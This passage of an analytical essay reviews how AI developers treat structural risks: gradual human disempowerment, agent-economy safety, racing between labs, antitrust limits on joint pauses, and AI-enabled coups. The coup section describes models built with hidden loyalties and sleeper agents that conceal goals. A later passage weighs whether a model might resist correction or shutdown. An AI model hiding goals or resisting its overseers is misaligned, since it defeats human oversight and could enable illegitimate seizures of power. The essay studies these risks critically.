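Some of these harms overlap with work the paper already includes. Shah and colleagues count sycophancy as misalignment. In one experiment they describe, a model's opinion of an argument agreed with the user's stated view 80% of the time. The paper's scope could therefore include a companion chatbot's flattery of a lonely user, but not the friendships that user neglects. The same change to the chatbot's training might help with both.

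The caveat that these examples "may or may not count as severe harm" is reasonable for AI companions or a lost sense of achievement. It is less convincing for gradual loss of control, because one of the works cited on the subject argues that it could lead to human extinction.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also set out that argument in a conference paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose control permanently even if AI improves slowly and no system ever tries to take over. Most work on existential risk from AI is instead about a sudden event, such as an AI system seizing control.

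The argument starts with why institutions serve people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxes, soldiers and, in democracies, votes. Media companies need people's attention. Because people can withhold these things, they have some influence even over leaders who do not care about them.

AI can remove much of this need. A company that uses AI for most of its work has less reason to keep its employees happy, and a government that gets its revenue from AI businesses rather than from wages has less reason to keep its citizens educated and content. The need for human labour has also limited which customs last, because a society whose customs left its members unable to work would fall behind others. That limit disappears once human work no longer matters to the economy.

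People in general can lose influence without anyone intending it, because each decision to replace them with AI can be sensible for whoever makes it. A firm automates a department because its rival has lower costs, and a minister asks an AI system to draft a law because the system writes a better draft more quickly.

The losses then reinforce one another. People who earn less can spend less on political campaigns, and a government that depends less on its citizens is less likely to protect their incomes. Culture produced by AI can make the process look normal or even admirable. One coauthor worries most about a version of this in which people come to accept that they should hand power to AI as quickly as possible. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

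An AI system that obeys its user does not prevent any of this. It may speed the process up, because an obedient and capable system is a better replacement for a person. The firm's AI works for the firm, and nobody has asked it to preserve the bargaining power of workers in general. A firm that did ask would bear the cost alone. Every AI system in this scenario could count as aligned by Google DeepMind's definition.

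Kulveit and colleagues also expect an institution's AI systems to serve the institution rather than the people officially in charge of it. If a government's AI systems serve the state as a whole, officials may end up approving decisions they do not really make. If they instead serve the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship.

### Who would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes a long case that the most convincing versions of this argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in control. It offers a guess that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

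The economic objection is that people can lose their wages and still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to the human owners of companies and other assets. AI advisers could invest that income well, and governments could tax any wages AI systems did earn.

The reply in defence of the paper is that ownership is less secure than it looks, because it depends on a state that enforces property rights. A worker who loses a lifetime's savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on investments cannot. Investors may also hold no shares in the companies that gain most from a rapid transformation. At the time of the exchange, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. The critic answers that AI systems would face the same restrictions, so the restrictions would favour wealthy human investors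 rather than AI.

On culture, the critic expects people with money to keep control of demand. The critic also expects those who fall for manipulative AI products to do visibly badly, and others to copy people who are flourishing. The authors reply that culture forms people's preferences in the first place, so whoever produces most of it influences what people want to buy. They add that anonymous social media accounts run by people with very little money already influence some very rich people.

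The sharpest disagreement is over whether political leaders and the heads of AI companies would let competition strip them of power. The critic doubts they would, since they are a small group, would have truthful AI systems advising them, and could agree to stop competing. The authors reply that there is often no obvious way to share the gains from an agreement, and that leaders might also accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century before their AI systems take over.

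The paper compares this to the British monarchy. The state still collects taxes in the king's name, but he can no longer spend them as he likes. Another participant in the debate objected that this history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one, since Charles I was executed, Parliament's supporters overthrew James II, and the American colonies rebelled.

The critics have the better case against the claim that literally everyone would lose power, but they have done much less to show that ordinary people would keep theirs. One critic accepts that states may stop serving citizens whose labour they no longer need, and that power may collect among capital owners, executives and officials without any of them planning it. For most people, that would be almost as bad as everyone losing power.

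The critic also suggests leaving the problem for later, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and AI can help them respond. That advice is sensible if people keep the means to respond, but risky if the early stages take away their income and political influence. The critic thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

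A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* (a LessWrong post) objected that corrigible AI, roughly AI that people can correct, would solve the problem. It would help people who notice that something has gone wrong, but a firm whose AI system is cutting costs as instructed may see nothing to correct.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises the argument on sociological grounds. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, examined the version by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Jedlička finds that the many feedback loops in these scenarios all make the danger worse. Neither scenario includes any that slow it, such as public opposition, and in both, society moves towards catastrophe with little resistance.

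This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline but, as Jedlička recognises, a weaker reason to expect a good outcome. People react to what they expect as well as to what happens, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing it will fail. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause major social conflict before the technology arrives, in which case what a developer tells the public about AI is part of the risk.

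### Google DeepMind's plan for groups of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) examines one kind of structural risk in detail. It came out in December 2025, eight months after the company's overview. All five authors work at Google DeepMind, and one, Sébastien Krier, was also a core contributor to the overview.

They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of AI agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could find the news and company filings, another could extract the figures, and a third could analyse the trends. A coordinating agent would assign the work and combine the results. With enough agents of different kinds, the group might be able to do most of what people can do. This could go unnoticed, because developers usually test one system at a time.

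Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence:

- Market design sets the rules under which agents trade with one another, inside an environment with controlled links to the outside world.
- Baseline safety sets minimum standards for each agent, such as a reliable way to switch it off.
- Monitoring looks for dangerous patterns across the whole group, including collusion and sudden jumps in ability.
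- Regulation adds legal liability, insurance and international standards.

The market rules are the most original part. An agent would have to deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes work, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity rose suspiciously fast. An agent that filled a shared database with repetitive text would pay a fee for making the database less useful to others.

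The paper also acknowledges that competition could undermine its plan. Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents might lose business to careless ones. The paper proposes safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but acknowledges that it is not always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

The plan builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper by Tomašev and other colleagues, which classifies economies of AI agents by whether somebody designed them and how open they are to the rest of the economy. By default, an agent economy would develop without a design and with few barriers around it. Tomašev and colleagues would prefer a designed one with controlled access. But restricting access would also make the agents less useful, because the connections that let them affect the real world are the same ones through which harm can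 spread beyond the agent economy.

The plan shows that technical researchers at a developer can work on some structural risks, and it covers the subject by the measure used for the overviews. But it is still mostly a proposal. It describes many of the measures as "yet to be fully developed in practice" and reports no trial of the whole system.

The plan also deals better with accidents and collusion among agents than with people's loss of influence. In the mature agent economy it describes, people mainly organise the agents and check their work. The plan acknowledges that people may be unable to keep up with the checking. A market like this could run safely by its own standards and still need little human labour, which is where the gradual disempowerment argument starts.

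The paper does identify one way developers influence more than their own models. Some write the common protocols that agents need to find and use one another's skills. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google Cloud's Agent2Agent. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may contribute as much to the emergence of a patchwork AGI as improvements in the agents themselves. They also warn that if standards make agents almost effortless to deploy, the agent economy may outgrow its safety measures. The companies that write the protocols could build in some protections, such as a verified owner for every agent, without waiting for a new public institution.

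### What developers can measure

Anthropic has approached structural risk through economics. On 7 May 2026, it published the research agenda of its Anthropic Institute, which includes work on how AI spreads through the economy (Anthropic, 2026). The company argues that access to a frontier developer's internal information helps with this research, as it does with safety research.

In September, the institute released a model of the American economy up to 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AI automates a growing share of cognitive work, which raises productivity and forces displaced workers to look for jobs in other occupations. It calculates what different rates of AI progress would mean for growth, wages and employment.

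Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents three scenarios for AI's economic effects and lets readers enter their own assumptions and see the results. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, the economy is growing by 15.4% a year by 2030, and unemployment reaches 11.9% overall and 17.9% among people who started in cognitive occupations. The substantial scenario lies between these two.

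Anthropic does not say which of its three scenarios for the AI economy is most likely, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Fortune adds that more than 200 economists, executives and researchers had called in July for more study of AI's economic effects, so the company was meeting an existing demand.

The remedies, however, are mostly for governments. Anthropic's *Economic policy responses* says that no "single actor can answer" the question of how to respond. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Jack Clark, who leads the institute, points out that very fast growth would give governments far more money to help workers, and advises policymakers to "get ready to spend". That is good advice if governments still want to help, but Kulveit and colleagues question whether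 they would once they no longer depended on those workers. A model of wages and growth cannot settle this.

Anthropic also has more direct evidence for assessing the argument. It reports that its users increasingly hand whole tasks to Claude instead of working through them together. This is an early sign of the kind of change Kulveit and colleagues describe, though it does not show that people are losing control, since someone who delegates a dull task may have more time for important decisions. Outsiders could hardly measure this trend without the company's records.

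Developers could also measure emotional reliance on chatbots. OpenAI's figures on psychosis and mania among ChatGPT users cover acute crises, but a person can depend heavily on a chatbot without experiencing either. To learn whether a chatbot causes reliance, a developer could randomly assign consenting users to slightly different versions and compare how the groups were doing months later. It could then change the product, which an outside researcher cannot do.

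### How much is beyond a developer's reach

Independent research gives Google DeepMind's position some support. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a route from widespread use of AI, through job losses, to people being unable to afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the response would have to come "downstream" of the technology, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

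The newer research therefore shows that developers can do useful work on structural risks, though these risks may still be harder for them to address than misuse or misalignment. Tomašev and colleagues found enough technical work to fill a long paper, and Anthropic can measure changes that governments would otherwise notice late. Shah and colleagues never claimed that developers have nothing useful to do about structural risks, but readers could easily infer this from an overview that gives these risks a single page.

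So far, developers have done more to research structural risks than to change their own conduct. Amodei wants policymakers to consider the pace at which AI replaces workers. Anthropic could also act on that pace itself by naming a level of delegation or job loss at which it would change how it sells Claude to employers, much as its safety framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Employers might switch to another company's model, and the causes of job loss are harder to establish than the results of a laboratory test. But Anthropic is unusually well placed to study those causes.

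## How the overviews treat racing between developers

Fear of losing customers to a competitor also affects safety work in general. Several of the developers' overviews mention racing but contain little about the authors' own part in it.

### Racing, or exposed to a race

Shah and colleagues put governance out of scope, but their passage on it warns of "a potential race to the bottom on safety". The passage presents Google DeepMind as exposed to a race that others might start, and does not discuss whether the company's own releases put pressure on anyone else.

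In 2023, OpenAI came closer to describing itself as a racer when it cited its Charter's clause on racing, which it would need only if it expected to race. Anthropic also came closer by accepting that its research could speed up deployment.

Companies can write about racing this way in good faith. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Felstead gives the example of a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused because, Felstead argues, none could be confident the others would follow.

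Some developers may have disagreed with the letter, so its failure is weaker evidence of a race than it looks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

### A simple model of a race

Shah and colleagues cite *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models the problem mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

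Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds a rival winning. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Winning is then worth about *s* − *d* to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The rival gains by undercutting when:

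*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*

The leader's safety level can therefore be at most *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for teams with full information.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5. The rival could still win by cutting its own safety to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. But letting the leader win is worth the same to the rival (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3), so it gains nothing by cutting safety.

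The two teams in this example have the same attitude to risk and to each other. The danger comes from the leader, which cuts back on safety to stay ahead. This differs from a case where a careful company suffers because of a careless one.

The paper also gives formulas for the average risk. The table applies them to teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 0.6, so the largest possible difference in capability equals 0.6 on the safety scale.

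| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, even its own | Chance of disaster if every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 25% | 52% |
| 2 | 1 | 70% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 70% | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 88% | 90% |

Fewer teams and less enmity both help, as one would expect. Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that information about rivals makes things worse. When everyone knows how close the race is, a narrow lead pushes the leader's safety level towards zero. Frontier developers publish test scores for their new models, so they are probably closer to this case, shown in the last column. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also make it harder for teams to build the trust they would need to reach an agreement.

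The model can also be used to test Shah and colleagues' point that one careful developer's restraint may achieve little. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a team that commits to a safety level in advance, but the outcome follows from their assumptions. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety was 0.5. If the leader commits to 0.6 instead, the rival wins with a safety level just under 0.4, and the world is less safe than before. If the leader commits to complete safety, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.8, so the world is safer than before even though the careful team loses.

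A third team can reverse this result. If it is 0.05 behind the second team, those two will race each other once the leader has committed to complete safety, and the second team can maintain a safety level of only 0.05/0.4, or about 0.13. So whether restraint backfires depends on how much safety the leader commits to and how close the other teams are to each other. Google DeepMind's passage on governance does not discuss either factor.

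These numbers illustrate the logic of a race and are not forecasts. In the model, there is a single finishing line, only the winner can cause a disaster, and every team feels the same enmity towards every other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest refinements such as uncertain information and different levels of enmity.

In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, one reader proposed adding a government regulator. A comment also suggested that teams might need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. This matters because the model assumes that precautions always slow a team down. If precautions also make a product more reliable or attract better staff, a team may not have to choose between safety and winning.

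### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic's strategy depends on safety being an advantage of this kind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the strategy a "Race to the Top" and stresses that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The idea is that Anthropic shows responsible practices are possible, and market pressure then leads other companies to copy them. Competitors can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its public analyses of risk should help outsiders oversee the industry.

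Amodei's main example is hiring. Many recruits have chosen Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for researchers. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. The pressure should also work best for cheap practices. Losing a few candidates might persuade a company to publish more safety research, but delaying a profitable model could cost it far more than those candidates are worth.

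Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He describes a tension in Anthropic's position, because a leading company has the most influence on others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". None of the overviews comes as close to describing the author's own company as a cause of the race. He believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, despite many mistakes, and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

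The independent evidence for a race to the top is thin and mixed. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and many other developers now have safety frameworks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the 2026 rewrite, Zvi counts the policy's influence on OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its successes. A race to the top would produce this spread of frameworks, though legal deadlines can explain some of the later ones.

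But four developers have weakened or dropped their promises to pause. Imitation can also spread weaker standards, and Zvi asks in his commentary why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't make. So far, companies seem more willing to copy one another's documents than to accept burdensome restraints. Researchers could test this properly by recording when each company adopted or abandoned a practice and how burdensome it was.

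### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Anthropic's framework shows how racing can change a company's promises. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, explains why the company changed its earlier policy, which promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen, so the change prepares for a problem the company expects.

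For each dangerous capability it lists, Anthropic's policy gives the company's own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has also adopted "competitor-contingent commitments", under which it aims to follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

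The two responses are similar for some dangers. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the industry standard for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons.

The gap is wider for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic would consider this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation had plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Under the industry recommendation, developers should then have a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe by stealing a model. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of AI development, which AI would search for threats. Completing these projects would improve security but might not satisfy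 the recommendation.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows OpenAI to loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's clause, by contrast, adds stricter commitments when competitors are careful.

Conditional promises can be useful because a company that fears being undercut may accept a strict standard if it knows its competitors will too. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports another reason for rewriting the policy. Under the old version, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could trigger very burdensome measures or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

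The weakness is that every company may wait for the others. If one careless developer can stop Anthropic's stricter commitments from applying, the least careful developer still sets the standard, which is the outcome the policy warns about. Much depends on which competitors count as relevant and how Anthropic becomes confident about their behaviour. The surest way to gain that confidence would be for the companies to agree on terms and check one another's compliance, but that may be illegal.

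### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

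The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause:

- If each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.
- If the developers sign a formal agreement with one another, a court might condemn it without considering the reasons for it.

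The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help to prove an illegal agreement.

Good intentions may not be a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any sale. But a company's lawyers might advise against risking years of litigation and triple damages.

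The dispute became public in September 2026, after Amodei proposed that companies coordinate on pacing. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that an agreement to slow down would make their subscriptions less valuable.

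The case relies on what the companies had published and told the press. The Next Web's *Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver* (2026) reported that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Public statements show that the companies favoured coordination and had begun to talk, but not whether they made a binding agreement to slow down.

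Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that want both safety regulation and exemptions from antitrust law (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration has described the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

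The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could save the leading companies a lot of money while preserving their lead. But that does not show they are lying about the danger, and The Next Web notes that even the complaint does not allege that their safety concerns are fake. The waiver Amodei asked for was also narrow, at least as he described it.

The claim that a broad antitrust exemption is unnecessary has better support. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. They suggested that companies could ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission to review a specific plan. One warned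 that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Felstead wants a narrow mechanism too, with conditions that prevent developers from using it to hide ordinary collusion. A March article in Lawfare had suggested that Congress could copy the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. A law requiring every developer to stop at specified thresholds would be simpler still, since obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy. Developers that sincerely want to slow down should be willing to accept public terms and government supervision, and their response to such conditions would be better evidence of their motives than the request for a waiver.

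Antitrust law may also help explain why the overviews contain so little about coordination. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead had already argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from useful cooperation on safety. The September complaint would make lawyers even more hesitant to let a company publish a plan to slow down alongside its competitors.

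Legal risk is a good reason to be careful about joint plans, but a much weaker one for a company to leave out its own part in the race. Google DeepMind could say which safety tests it would refuse to shorten if a competitor pulled ahead, or how long a delay it would accept to finish them. The legal risk should be small if the company made these decisions alone and did not invite others to match them.

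## Concentration of power, including power held by the developer

A company that won the race to build AGI would have more capable AI than anyone else, and the few people who run the company would decide how to use it. Google DeepMind's overview has no obvious category for deliberate harm by those people, because it defines both misuse and misalignment as going against the developer's intent.

### A coup that fits none of the four areas

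Suppose the chief executive of a leading AI company has replaced most of its engineers with AI systems that follow orders. The executive has them give the next model a hidden loyalty to the executive, so that it works normally for customers until the executive orders otherwise. The army buys drones that run on this model. The drones later surround the parliament building, and the executive takes over the government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research nonprofit, includes a similar scenario in which the culprit runs a government AI project.

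The definitions that Shah and colleagues use rule out each area in turn:

- The coup is not misuse, because the head of the developer gave the order, so it was not against the developer's intent.
- It is not misalignment, because the drones did what the developer wanted.
- It is not a mistake, because the drones' AI knew what it was doing.
- It is not a structural risk, because one person could have prevented it by behaving differently.

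A defender of the paper could read "the developer" as the company, not the person in charge of it. An executive who secretly broke company rules would then be a hostile insider, and some of the paper's security measures would apply. This reading doesn't help if the board approves the executive's actions or if no company rule forbids them.

Orders from a government are harder to classify. A use that the developer willingly agrees to is not misuse, but a company that objects and then gives in might call the government's use misuse. Even then, the paper's defences against misuse depend on the developer keeping hostile users out, and in this case the developer has given a hostile user access.

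Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their four areas don't cover every risk. But someone who used them as a checklist could complete it without asking who can give the AI orders.

The question was known at the time. Forethought published its report on 15 April 2025, less than two weeks after Google DeepMind's paper came out. The report's acknowledgements list Vlad Mikulik, a core contributor to the Google DeepMind paper, among the people who gave comments.

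### How a small group could seize power

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought, but mature democracies rarely have them. One reason is that soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so anyone planning a coup has to persuade enough of them to change sides. An army of AI-controlled robots would remove that obstacle. The army could be small, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could stop other forces from intervening.

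Forethought is concerned with AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks. It estimates that by 2030 a single project might run 1 to 10 billion copies of such a system, which would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people because the copies never stop working. This estimate rests on the big assumption that AI will use computing power as efficiently as the human brain. The argument would still hold with far fewer copies, as long as nobody else had anything comparable.

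Forethought's report describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. In the most open one, an institution's AI workforce obeys a single leader. Forethought doesn't expect many institutions to choose this outright, but it shows how ordinary decisions could lead there. Managers at an AI company might reject ethical limits on their AI engineers because they would slow down work. The AI engineers would then follow any legal instruction, which might include building a hidden loyalty into the next model, since that may not be illegal. An army in a hurry might train its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without deciding which takes priority.

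Forethought recommends setting rules before anyone needs them. Developers would add a ban on helping with coups to their model specs, which are documents that describe how a model should behave and that developers use in training. Contracts with governments would contain similar terms. Armies would divide command so that no one person could direct enough AI systems to take over, perhaps by requiring several officials to approve a large operation.

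A hidden loyalty is harder to guard against because the model seems to serve its owner. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal their goals until they have a chance to act on them. In 2025, an insider would have found it very difficult to build a hidden loyalty into a major commercial model without colleagues noticing. Once AI does the research, there may be no colleagues to notice, and each disloyal generation of models could build the same loyalty into the next.

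Forethought proposes both inspection and security measures. Outside auditors would examine the model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Inside the company, different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review every piece of code. Staff would record a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that others could detect later tampering. Armies would buy systems from several suppliers, and those systems would have to use models from different AI developers, because one developer's model could otherwise corrupt them all.

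A small group could also have much better AI than everyone else. Rising costs may reduce the number of leading developers, and a government could merge those that remain into one national project. Executives could demand a version of their company's model without safeguards or monitoring, arguing that it would make them more productive. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI were improving itself quickly, those months could give insiders an enormous advantage.

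The remedy for concentrated power is for more people to know about the strongest models and be able to use them. Forethought wants companies to tell employees, independent auditors and legislators from all major parties what their internal models can do. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers, and advises governments against a single national project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

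A leader determined to seize power could try to remove all of these safeguards. Forethought replies that a company or government can't change some of them, such as contract terms, on its own. That is weak protection against a government, which may be able to press a supplier into accepting new terms. Forethought's point about opportunists is more convincing. Many people who would never plan a coup might still take power if it were easy, and even removable safeguards could keep it from being easy.

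These scenarios are hypothetical and involve AI well beyond what existed in April 2025. But the safeguards take time to build, and most would have to be in place before the danger became visible.

### What developers have written about their own power

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, contains the frankest discussion by a company leader. Amodei ranks four groups that might use AI to seize or abuse power, based on their access to AI, existing political power and history of repression. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI and undemocratic countries with large data centres. AI companies are fourth. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his remark that it was "somewhat awkward" for him to include them.

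Amodei includes AI companies because they control large data centres, train the most capable models and know best how to use them. Some are also in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. A company lacks the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what it would need to do to build an autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious. But he thinks a company could use its products to brainwash its customers.

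Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance can deal with this, because it is meant to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. He suggests that companies could publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, use their products for propaganda or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. The promise about computing power would address one of Forethought's main fears. However, he presents these promises as something companies might find valuable and does not make them on Anthropic's behalf.

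Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it "curious" that AI companies ranked only fourth. The order makes sense if existing political power and past repression matter most, but less sense if access to AI does, since developers have their own models before any government does. Forethought names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely culprits and does not put companies at the bottom.

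Elsewhere, Amodei has expressed unease about his own position. In a television interview in November 2025, he argued that the heads of big technology companies should make fewer of the decisions about AI's future (Rogelberg, 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*).

Anthropic has gone further in its constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026 and uses to train its models. The constitution forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. It asks Claude to see itself as one of the many hands that such a takeover has always needed, and to refuse even if Anthropic makes the request. This closely resembles the rule Forethought recommends for model specs, and it covers the case Google DeepMind's definitions miss.

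The rule depends on the training and the people in charge of it. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's goal for 2026 of a Claude that "almost never" goes against the spirit of its constitution. The constitution applies to the models Anthropic offers for general use, but an executive who controlled training could have another model trained without it. This is why Forethought wants audits and internal security as well as rules.

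A model that can refuse its developer also makes safety work harder. Developers need to be able to correct or switch off a model that has gone wrong, and the model might mistake a proper correction for an abuse of power. One option is to let the model refuse to take part in a plan but never let it resist a shutdown. This would keep the model from assisting an abuse of power, but the executive could still replace it with a more obedient model.

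OpenAI committed in its 2018 Charter to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Its later plans also address this, and its national security principles rule out some government uses. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that in the last week of October 2026 OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, and that Altman argued against a single superintelligence in a podcast interview. Having many AI systems would give some protection against one company or state dominating the rest, but it would not restrict what OpenAI's executives could do with OpenAI's own systems.

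Developers have given some attention to the concentration of power, and Anthropic addresses it in training Claude. But their published material is stronger on what a model should refuse than on what would stop a senior executive from bypassing the refusal.

### Who controls the companies

Rules for a company's leaders work only if somebody can enforce them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, sets out who would have that power. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company would have five classes of common stock and sell only one of them.

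At Anthropic, a single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most questions, and a company owned by the seven co-founders holds it. The main exception is the board, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares, elects a majority of the directors. Public shareholders get almost no control. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they can do this without losing the special share's votes. Their control ends once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

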